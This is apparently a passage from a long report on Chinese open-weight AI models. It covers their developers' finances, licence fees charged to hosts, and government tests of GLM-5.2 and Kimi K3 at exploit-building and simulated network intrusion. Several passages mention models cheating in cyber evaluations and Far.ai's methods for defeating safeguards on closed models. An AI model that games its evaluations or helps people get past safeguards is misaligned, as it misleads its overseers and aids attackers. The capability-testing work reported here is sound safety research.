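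A duty on the developer can therefore have most of its effect before the weights are published, while one organisation still holds every copy. The duty has to rest on a forecast of what other people will be able to do with the weights. A developer whom the law cannot reach in practice may never make that forecast, and people in California can still download its model.

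## Chinese developers between open release and revenue

Nearly all the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers, over whom American legislators have little practical power. Whether these companies keep publishing their models depends a good deal on whether they can fund the next one. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI (also called Zhipu) all became known abroad for models anyone could download. Alibaba began keeping some of its leading models closed in September 2025, and Z.AI later did the same. In the summer of 2026, Moonshot and Alibaba sought a compromise in which they would publish their best models but ask large hosts for a share of the revenue.

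### Why they published

A company with the second-best model has trouble selling it but can still gain recognition by giving it away. According to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* (spring 2026), Chinese developers won users worldwide this way with models worse than the best American ones. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, its competitors spent the rest of the year trying to match it with open models of their own.

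They also had few chips. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* estimates that Chinese companies will spend $139 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, against about $800 billion in the United States. The gap between individual developers is even larger, with Anthropic spending more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as Z.AI and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A developer this short of chips has to choose between training its next model and serving customers with the current one. If it publishes the weights, hosts abroad can serve those customers on their own chips, and the developer loses revenue that it might not have had the capacity to earn.

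This reason is getting weaker. Rhodium reports that Chinese factories are supplying more chips and that access to one of Nvidia's advanced chips appears to be easing. The delivery company Meituan claimed to have trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese processors, according to Fortune (2026).

Many foreign companies would not send their data to a Chinese host. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* reports that Airbnb told CNBC it made limited use of Chinese open-weight models, and only through certified American providers. When the software company Ollama began offering Moonshot's Kimi K3 in August 2026, it advertised that it ran the model in the United States and Europe and did not retain data. 一色's *あなたが使うAIの「中身」、実は中国モデルかも 米企業のAPI利用で58％*, an article on a Japanese technology site, took this as a sign of what worries business customers most. Z.AI loses nothing when an American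 host sells Z.AI's model to a company that would never have bought from Z.AI itself, and publishing the model is the only way to reach that company.

The Chinese government encouraged open release too. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) concludes that government support was a substantial factor in the success of Chinese open-weight models, though not the only one, and that this support might not last. China as a whole may gain more from open models than their developers do. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that these models let factories, logistics companies and robot makers adopt AI cheaply. But ChinaTalk found that officials had praised open source without funding it, and expected the state to keep spending its money on chips.

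Unlike the smaller developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI, Alibaba has a large cloud business that gives it a commercial reason to release open models. People who use its free models often rent computers to run them on, and Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has said that open models increase demand for cloud services. In the second quarter of 2026, Alibaba earned $7.1 billion from AI cloud and computing services, far more than it earned from selling access to models. Its models complement something it sells, as Meta's did when it published Llama.

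### Why Alibaba and Z.AI closed some models

In September 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3-Max, its largest model at the time, only through its own services. The following spring it did the same with Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni, and Z.AI kept GLM-5-Turbo closed. Both companies continued to release other models with open weights.

ChinaTalk's explanation was that the Chinese developers needed to make money. Investors had given them far less than they had given American competitors. Gulf investors, for example, had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.AI, compared with roughly $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. Smaller open models could still attract customers, but ChinaTalk did not think the revenue from them could pay for the enormous data centres the next generation would need.

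Changes in Z.AI's business had also made publishing its weights more costly. In 2025 it earned 73.7 per cent of its revenue by installing customised models for government bodies, state-owned companies and banks. These customers pay for months of work by Z.AI's engineers, which a free copy of the weights doesn't replace. But the work grew almost as fast as the sales, so Z.AI cut back on installations. By the first half of 2026 they brought in only 13.5 per cent of revenue, and the company was concentrating on its API and standard cloud services, which any host with the weights can also offer.

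*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) offers a more general explanation. It compares the long-run value to a developer of keeping a model open with the value of closing it. Both depend on the model's quality, and an open model improves through other people's investment as well as the developer's own. The paper proves that if the two values are equal at some level of quality, closing is worth more just above that level and staying open is worth more just below it. The value of closing also falls as a competitor's model gets better.

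This fits a company that publishes its models while it is behind and starts closing them once people would pay for them. It also suggests why a company might reconsider when a competitor publishes something just as good. The paper considers only two choices, but a developer can also publish the weights and charge some users.

ChinaTalk predicted that even an astonishing new release from DeepSeek would not change the other developers' finances. It was right that they needed revenue, but within four months Moonshot published Kimi K3, then one of the most capable models in the world. Z.AI published GLM-5.3 in August.

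### How hosts took over GLM-5.3 Flash

Z.AI also published a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, that month. The model's first three weeks show how quickly a developer can lose customers to third-party hosts. The figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can reach many models and hosts through a single interface. Epoch AI analysed them in a report on how Chinese developers earn money. 张 summarised that report in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn in October 2026.

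On 26 August Z.AI put the model on OpenRouter at half price and published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone sell access without paying the developer. Other hosts began offering the model within hours. There were 12 after a day and 26 by 15 September, and eight charged less than Z.AI. Over 20 days, Z.AI's share of the model's paid tokens fell from 88 to 22 per cent, although total use rose by 17 per cent.

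Suppose customers used 100 units a day at the start, of which Z.AI served 88 and other hosts 12. Twenty days later customers used 117 units a day, and Z.AI served 22 per cent of them, or about 26. Its volume had fallen by about 70 per cent, while the other hosts' volume had risen to about 91 units. Total use would have had to reach 400 units a day for Z.AI to keep serving 88 with a 22 per cent share. The market did grow, as developers often argue it will when they defend free release, but far too little to make up for Z.AI's lost share.

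The launch discount makes the loss of revenue harder to estimate. If Z.AI was charging full price by the end of the period, it earned twice as much per unit as at the start. If the price rose from 50 cents to $1 a unit, for example, daily revenue would have fallen from $44 to about $26, or roughly 40 per cent instead of 70. The end of the discount would also have driven some customers away from Z.AI whatever other hosts did, but those customers could keep using the same model only because other hosts had the weights.

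Z.AI's starting share was also unusually high. Before the launch, it had offered the model free on OpenRouter under the name Ox Alpha, without revealing who had made it, according to The Interline. Many early users were therefore already connected to Z.AI, and its competitors had hardly begun offering the model on the first day. Z.AI's share was bound to fall from 88 per cent once others could sell the model. The 22 per cent it had left is more informative, though 20 days is too short to know whether its share settled there.

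OpenRouter is also only one, unusually competitive, part of the market. Its customers can change hosts by altering a setting, and sometimes OpenRouter changes hosts for them. A company that has signed a yearly contract or subscribed to Z.AI's coding plan can't switch so easily. Z.AI's total revenue grew during the same weeks. Rhodium's estimate, quoted in Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026), put its annualized revenue at about $1.6 billion in August, 20 times the January level. On 16 September Z.AI told investors that the figure had reached $1.8 billion. A developer can evidently lose most of the sales of one open model in one marketplace and still grow fast, though it is unclear how much faster Z.AI would have grown as the only seller.

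Customers seem much less sensitive to price when they choose between different models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter use, found that a 10 per cent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. If that relationship held for a single developer that cut its price by 10 per cent, its revenue would fall by more than 9 per cent. The comparison can't establish cause, since expensive models are often better and people use them for that reason. But it fits what happened to GLM-5.3 Flash. Someone who prefers Claude's answers has to pay Anthropic's price for them, while someone who prefers GLM-5.3 Flash can get the same model from 26 other companies, so Z.AI can charge extra only for things like speed and reliability. Z.AI may be at a disadvantage on those too, since it lost most of the market even though 18 of the 26 hosts did not undercut it.

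### DeepSeek's small share and high margin

Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek received an even smaller share of the spending on its own models, about 8 per cent. 张's summary seems to apply this figure to all customers, but a South China Morning Post article, translated by a Russian site, applies it to spending through OpenRouter. The narrower reading is more plausible. DeepSeek's revenue is at most about $1 billion a year. If that were 8 per cent of all spending on its models, the total would be $12.5 billion, more than China's six leading AI developers together earn from AI.

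Yet DeepSeek earns an estimated gross margin of 70 to 80 per cent on API sales of its V4 models. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying the direct cost of serving customers, but before paying for training. Z.AI's API margin was 18.9 per cent in 2025 and 24.6 per cent in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's margin at 85 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model. At its 2026 margin, Z.AI has to sell about three and a half times as much as Anthropic to have the same amount left for training.

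DeepSeek therefore shows that publishing weights need not destroy a developer's margin. Epoch AI attributed DeepSeek's margin mainly to efficient inference and to the company's use of more than 70 per cent of its computing for training, which leaves a small service to run. MiniMax also earned a margin of 69.4 per cent on its API and business services in the first nine months of 2025. Z.AI's low margin must then have causes besides openness, such as less efficient inference or lower prices. Competition among Chinese developers has been fierce. Zhou (2026) reports in *The Price of Intelligence* that some cut their API prices by as much as 99 per cent over six months.

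But a high margin and a small share may result from the same decision. DonanımHaber's *Çinli yapay zekâlar kullanımda zirvedeler ama gelir üretmekte zorlanıyorlar* reported that on 16 September another host was selling DeepSeek's V4 Pro for 87 per cent less than DeepSeek was. DeepSeek had not matched that price, keeping the customers who were willing to pay more and giving up the others.

The cheapest price is surprisingly low. If DeepSeek keeps 70 to 80 cents of each dollar it charges, it spends 20 to 30 cents on serving the customer, yet the other host charged only 13 cents where DeepSeek charged a dollar. That host may have had cheaper computing, run a compressed version of the model or accepted a loss to attract customers. DeepSeek could have matched the price profitably only if V4 Pro costs it much less to serve than its other V4 models.

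### The gap in revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about ten times as much as the six leading Chinese developers. The estimates below are annualised by multiplying a recent month's revenue by twelve. They come from Epoch AI's report and from Rhodium's figures, listed in China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026).

| Developer | Annualised AI revenue, September 2026 |
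|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.AI | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | $0.5 billion (Rhodium) or $1 billion (Epoch AI) |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover access to models through their clouds, so they leave out much of what AI earns for these companies. For instance, producers use ByteDance's closed video generator, Seedance, to make short dramas and then advertise them on ByteDance's platform, where their ad spending has reached about 120 million yuan on the busiest days.

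Openness explains only some of the revenue gap. Chinese subscriptions are also cheaper. Z.AI charges about 79 yuan, roughly $11, for the premium version of its chatbot, while ChatGPT Plus starts at $20. Few people pay in either country. About 6 per cent of the users of MiniMax's apps did in 2025, compared with 5 per cent for ChatGPT. But Anthropic sells expensive plans to people who rely on its models for work. Andreessen Horowitz figures put 7.3 per cent of Claude's paying subscribers on its top individual tier, which starts at $100 a month. American developers also have stronger models and far more chips to run them on. ByteDance's AI revenue is also tiny compared with OpenAI's, even though some of its models are closed.

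### Many tokens and little money

Open-weight models have a much larger share of use than of spending. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied daily use on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Nagle wrote in the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* that closed models accounted for about 80 per cent of tokens and 96 per cent of revenue, and cost six times as much on average. That left open models with about 20 per cent of tokens and 4 per cent of revenue.

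Nagle and Yue concluded that many customers were wasting money. They calculated what customers would save by switching from closed models to open ones that scored better and cost less. Average prices would fall by more than 70 per cent, and the whole market would save about $25 billion in 2025. They suspected that customers stayed with closed models because of the trouble of switching, brand loyalty or ignorance of the alternatives.

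Customers may also have paid more for closed models because they got better work from them. Some private tests suggest that public benchmarks overstate the abilities of open models. The extrapolation also rests on a small share of the market, because OpenRouter handled only about 1 per cent of the world's spending on inference, according to MIT Sloan. Nagle expected its users to be more willing than most to try open models, so closed models probably had an even larger share elsewhere.

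Use has since shifted towards open-weight models, which handled more than 70 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens by September 2026, according to DonanımHaber. Spending shifted much less. Anthropic received over half the money with 14.8 per cent of the tokens, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026), which used OpenRouter's data. Anthropic's customers therefore paid, on average, more than five times as much per token as other developers' customers.

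Vercel, which runs websites and AI applications for programmers, has data from a different group of customers. In June 2026 open-weight models processed 29 per cent of its tokens but accounted for less than 4 per cent of spending, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. Anthropic's models processed 32 per cent of the tokens and accounted for 61 per cent of spending, about 14 times as much per token as the open-weight models.

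Ordinary businesses have moved more slowly. Ramp, which handles companies' expenses, found that 6.1 per cent of its customers that pay for AI paid a platform for hosting open models in July 2026, up from 4.5 per cent in January, Fortune reported. OpenRouter's rankings regularly show Chinese models far ahead of American ones. These rankings are useful for learning what programmers choose when switching is easy, but they are a poor guide to which developers can afford the next training run.

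Price explains much of the difference between token use and spending. Rhodium, using data from Artificial Analysis, put the cost of a typical task at 4 to 50 cents with Chinese models and $2 to $4 with Claude. At these prices, a Chinese developer could handle ten times as many tasks as Anthropic and still earn less.

### Charging the hosts

On 27 July 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, whose cyber abilities several governments have since tested. The model has a modified MIT licence, which requires any company that sells access to models as a service and has annual revenue above $20 million to reach a commercial agreement with Moonshot. Companies that use K3 only internally are exempt. Moonshot has sought up to 30 per cent of the revenue that Amazon, Microsoft and Google earn from hosting the model.

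According to The Indian Express, two people familiar with Alibaba's plans told reporters in August that the company intended to attach a similar condition to Qwen3.8-Max but had not yet decided on the percentage. Park (2026), in *Chinese Open-Weight Frontier Compresses*, observed that developers that summer published small "Flash" models under the MIT licence to attract users and attached revenue conditions to their largest models.

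Neither company has explained in detail why it chose this arrangement over a closed release, but the commercial reasons are fairly clear. Publishing the model still lets the developer reach customers who distrust Chinese hosts, and other companies can run it on their own chips. The fee gives the developer a share of sales it could not have made itself. Once Moonshot had published a model close to the best in the world, Alibaba would also have had trouble persuading foreign customers to depend on a closed Chinese one.

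K3's size also makes a fee on large hosts more effective. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* puts Z.AI's model at about 750 billion parameters and describes this as a third of K3. Few companies own machines that can run a model with more than two trillion parameters, so most K3 users must use a host. The fee therefore covers much of K3's commercial use, but it would miss most use of a model that fits on an office computer.

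Several hosts have agreed to pay. The American cloud company DigitalOcean confirmed a commercial agreement with Moonshot, and the Chinese company Chinasoft disclosed a revenue-sharing agreement with it. They signed even as the White House accused Moonshot of stealing technology from Anthropic, an accusation Chinese officials denied. Amazon began offering K3 in September and Z.AI's GLM-5.3 in October. Amazon will share revenue from GLM-5.3 with Z.AI, according to a Chinese report cited by the South China Morning Post.

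### Whether developers can collect the fees

Moonshot's legal position is uncertain because copyright may not cover its model's weights. A licence is strongest when it permits something the law would otherwise forbid, such as copying a protected work. American copyright generally protects only what a human author created, and an automated process produces the weights. If a court decided that nobody holds copyright in them, Moonshot could still try to enforce the licence as a contract, which would help against a company that had accepted the terms but probably not against one that got the weights from somebody else.

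Moonshot would also have to find out who was using the model and how much they earned from it. In March 2026 Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, launched a model called Composer 2 without saying what it was built on. Within a day a programmer noticed an identifier for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the data that Cursor's service sent out. Cursor admitted the connection, and one of its founders said that not disclosing it had been a mistake. A company that wanted to hide its use of K3 could change the identifier. It is also unclear whether a licence like K3's would treat a company like Cursor as a host, because Cursor had trained its model further and sells a programming tool rather than access to K2.5.

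The commercial reasons to pay are stronger than the legal ones. DigitalOcean's chief executive, Paddy Srinivasan, said that hosts pay developers for help running a model efficiently and early access to the next version. A host that refuses to sign can't get either through a court. Early access is especially valuable when a dozen competitors can offer a new model within a day of its release. Large cloud companies also have reputations to protect, and Moonshot can easily see whether they are selling K3.

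Small hosts have less to lose by breaking the licence, and the fee gives them a reason to do so. If a host spends $1 on computing for every million tokens and owes Moonshot 30 per cent of its revenue, it has to charge $1.43 to break even, because 70 per cent of $1.43 is $1. A competitor that ignores the licence can charge $1.20 and make a profit. Moonshot exempts companies with revenue below $20 million, so the smallest hosts can charge that price legally. Large hosts that pay the fee would then lose customers to cheaper competitors, and might ask for a lower rate.

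Moonshot can therefore probably collect money from a few large companies, as long as it keeps making models they want to offer early. Those companies do much of the world's hosting, so this could still be a useful sum.

### Whether fees could pay for a frontier model

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. A developer that received 30 per cent of hosts' sales of its models would collect that much only if those sales reached $33 billion a quarter, or $133 billion a year, which is more than OpenAI and Anthropic earn together.

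This comparison overstates what a developer that licenses its model would have to spend, because much of Anthropic's computing serves customers, a cost that licensing leaves to the hosts. If only a third of the spending went on research and training, hosts would still have to sell about $44 billion a year, four times what the six Chinese developers now earn from AI combined. Few hosts would also pay the full 30 per cent.

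A less ambitious developer needs far less. At the same rate, fees would cover a $300 million training run if hosts sold $1 billion of access to the model. That seems possible for a model as popular as K3, though staff, failed experiments and research on the next model would add a lot to the cost. Fees on this scale could support a company that stays some months behind the frontier and uses its computing power carefully, but not one that tries to match Anthropic's spending.

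For now, investors make up the difference. In September Rhodium put Moonshot's valuation at about 50 times its annual revenue and DeepSeek's at 163 times, compared with 34 for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic. Epoch AI's higher estimate of DeepSeek's revenue would lower its multiple to about 74. Moonshot and DeepSeek were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Rhodium expects Chinese developers' growth to depend on the stock market. Investors buying at these prices are counting on much higher revenue later. If licence fees don't provide it, investors will have a reason to press for closed models.

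Developers can also sell access to a model for a while before they publish its weights. Z.AI offered GLM-5.3 first to subscribers of its coding plan and said the weights would follow in two weeks. It said it delayed the release because of the risk of cyberattacks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), but the delay also kept other hosts from competing with it for two weeks. A longer delay would bring in more money and give defenders more time to prepare. Licence fees don't improve security in this way, since an attacker can download K3 as easily as any other open-weight model without owing Moonshot a fee.

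## Government tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Licence fees don't matter to someone who downloads a model to attack a hospital's network. The danger depends on what the model can do. In July 2026 the British and American governments published tests of two Chinese open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Both were months behind the best closed models at breaking into computers. In December AISI, the British institute, reported that two closed OpenAI models had taken over a much better defended network than the one in the July tests. British officials expect open-weight models to reach that level during 2027.

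### How AISI measures the lag

AISI measures capability lag by giving an open-weight model the same tasks as a series of closed models and finding the leading closed model that it roughly matches. On one set of tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released that February, so its lag was four months. This figure depends partly on when closed developers release their models. If Anthropic and OpenAI had held those two back until April, GLM-5.2's lag would have been two months with no change in its capability.

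For that comparison, AISI used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, working out what a piece of software does without its source code, or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen need only a general technical background, 25 suit someone with one to three years in cybersecurity, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

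GLM-5.2 matched the February models at all four levels, but the top level had only eight tasks, so the agreement could be partly luck. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The institute repeated the comparison with all 96 tasks in its collection and 20 times as many tokens, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones. In its internal tests, the institute had found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged by six to ten months.

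A real intrusion takes many steps, and an early mistake can ruin the rest, so AISI also tests models on simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The attacker starts with a foothold and has to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens.

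GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before it and was not among the best closed models even then. AISI's published range of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the newer closed models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the network.

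AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has only a few ranges. It also can't tell why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 may not have known how to carry out the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan. The second would be less reassuring, because developers are working hard for commercial reasons to improve models at long tasks of every kind, and that improvement would also make the models better at breaking into networks.

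The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Someone trying the same attack on thousands of companies may prefer the cheaper model even if it fails more often. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so an attacker's costs could differ.

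### The American assessment of GLM-5.2

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found that the model's cyber abilities matched those of Opus 4.6, the same result as on AISI's short tasks. Its general abilities were closer to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so it was six months behind in general ability.

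To combine results from many tests, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI reports ability on a scale where each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher solves it about 91 per cent of the time. The method allows comparisons between models that took somewhat different tests, but a single number for each model hides large differences between subjects, which the percentage scores below show.

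| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Security puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Browser exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

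The mathematics and science tests have become too easy to separate these models. PortBench, a software test, is more informative because CAISI wrote it and keeps it private, so developers can't have trained on its questions. Z.AI had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. This supports the suspicion that public benchmarks overstate the abilities of open-weight models, at least in programming.

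### Kimi K3 and the unfinished exploits

Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July. The two governments tested it together and released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot published the weights.

The testers used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable software and its fix, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns partial credit for milestones, beginning with reaching the faulty code and making it crash. The most serious milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

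K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, but it did not complete an exploit by achieving arbitrary code execution in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable closed models did so in 20 on average. The scores understate how much this difference matters to a victim, because hijacking a browser can expose everything on the computer, while crashing it is only a nuisance. A skilled attacker might still save time by building on K3's partial work.

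On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. TechInformed noted that reaching step 17 takes less than half the total work, since later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

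K3's one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from less than 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, so it doesn't establish whether K3 was worse than GPT-5.5, which had succeeded three times in ten that spring. Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete the network, in April. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported in May that Mythos Preview had succeeded six times in ten in a later round of tests. K3 first completed the network about three months after Mythos Preview did, and was probably still less reliable.

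Irregular, an AI security company, reports similar findings in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. At the end of 2025, every model with published results scored zero on Irregular's hardest set of long scenarios. Closed models began solving some of them in early 2026, and K3 has now solved some too. Irregular thought K3's cybersecurity knowledge was sufficient, but that over long operations the model was less reliable and efficient than the best closed models and worse at recovering from setbacks.

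The Decoder suggested that K3's results also support American accusations that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models. Distillation could explain the pattern, because a model trained on another model's answers learns little about subjects that the other model's safeguards block. But a shortage of chips or of good training exercises could produce the same weakness, so the cause can't be determined from the test scores alone.

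### Ability and usable help

CAISI and AISI turned off the outer safeguards of the American models for these comparisons to measure what the models can do. The public gets those models with the safeguards on, so a criminal choosing between models may face a quite different comparison. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on the simulated network, and GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit tasks CAISI used to check for refusals. GLM-5.2 did refuse most requests with openly malicious wording, but CAISI pointed out that anyone running the weights can remove such refusals.

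The safety nonprofit SaferAI found the same contrast. It placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in cybersecurity and biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the cybersecurity test. GLM-5.2 was therefore more useful to an attacker who couldn't get around those refusals, even though it was the weaker model. Hugging Face has also used it for defence. Some closed models are less well protected than Opus 4.7. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of general methods for defeating the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

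### Defenders, budgets and tuning

Neither the short tasks nor The Last Ones includes anyone trying to stop the attack. The simulated company has no security staff or defensive software, its designers built in a route for the attacker to find, and a model is not penalised for setting off alarms. A hospital with competent security staff would be a harder target, but many organisations have few such staff.

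Other conditions probably made the open-weight models look weaker than they are. AISI did not adjust its software for each one, and thinks it may have slightly underestimated them. A serious attacker could also fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning barely improved gpt-oss at cyberattacks, but K3 has fewer of the general weaknesses that held gpt-oss back.

Results also depend on how much computing a model is allowed. AISI has found that allowing more changes which tasks models can solve and how fast the frontier appears to advance. CAISI stopped GLM-5.2 after 300 messages on each ExploitBench task. In October, researchers at Epoch AI spent roughly $1,000 per exploit on its successor, GLM-5.3, and obtained working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser. The model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model, the browser and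 the budget all differed from those in the K3 test, so the better result can't be attributed to any one of them. But GLM-5.3 came out only a month after K3, so K3's zero out of 41 was clearly not a lasting limit on open-weight models.

Evaluators can also overestimate a model's skill. AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and cheating that goes unnoticed inflates the results. K3's place on CAISI's overall cyber scale also rests on ExploitBench alone, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the agencies could run. They called their assessment preliminary.

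### Little evidence on biology

The government tests provide almost no evidence of how far open-weight models lag in biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, and a confident wrong answer could mislead a would-be attacker. The finding is therefore evidence about GLM-5.2's refusals, not its knowledge.

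*An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026) tested a model that Moonshot had released in January 2026 without publishing a safety evaluation. The model's abilities in dangerous fields of science were similar to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both only a few months old at the time, but it refused far fewer requests related to chemical, biological and other weapons. The researchers did not think it could match the best closed models at finding and exploiting software flaws by itself. Similarly, in Meta's tests that spring, the strongest of the unnamed open-weight models did about as well as Muse Spark on biological tasks.

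The lag in biology may therefore be shorter than in cybersecurity, but nobody has measured it with anything like AISI's set of 70 tasks, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other subjects. What closed models can already do in biology is still a reason for concern. According to AISI, by December 2025 they outperformed experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory procedures and troubleshooting experiments. If open-weight models are less than a year behind in biology, some can do the same now.

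### Is the general gap widening or narrowing?

CAISI's successive assessments suggest the gap has narrowed. In November 2025 it found Kimi K2 Thinking, then the leading Chinese model, worse at cybersecurity and software tasks than Claude Opus 4, released that May. In April 2026 it judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind in general ability, and two months later it put GLM-5.2 six months behind. By early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on Raschka's index.

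On some defensive tasks, the best open-weight models nearly match the best closed ones. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested models on turning reports about attackers into rules that detect them. On each measure, the best open-weight model scored within 0.04 of the best closed model on a scale from 0 to 1, though the typical closed model still beat the typical open-weight one on most measures.

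Epoch AI, by contrast, found that the average lag in general ability grew slightly, from an October 2025 estimate of three months (about seven points on its index) to four months (eight points) for models released from January to May 2026. One strong release could reverse that change. In cybersecurity, Epoch's October figure for GLM-5.3 is a lag of six to seven months, near the top of AISI's range for GLM-5.2. The two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't show that the lag grew over the summer.

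Part of the disagreement comes from measuring the gap in months. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 reached that level. Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. When closed models improve faster, open-weight models can fall further behind in ability while staying the same number of months behind.

AISI measures the length of cyber tasks that the best models complete 80 per cent of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. If open-weight models are always six months behind, the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open-weight models can when the doubling time is eight months, and 2.4 times as long when it is 4.7 months.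 To keep the ratio at 1.7, the lag would have to fall from six months to three and a half. AISI's estimate of the lag fell by about that much, from a range of six to ten months to one of four to seven, so open-weight developers may have progressed much faster in 2026 without narrowing the capability gap.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. In September OpenAI reported a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, but Fortune (2026) described OpenAI's test as having 20 flaws, so the score isn't directly comparable with K3's.

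### The December result and when an open-weight model might match it

AISI spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The network belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive research. It has strict controls on administrators' accounts, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automatic protection on its machines. AISI did not deliberately include a route through it. To solve it, a model has to take control of the research section.

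GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both Astra models devised and tested techniques that AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

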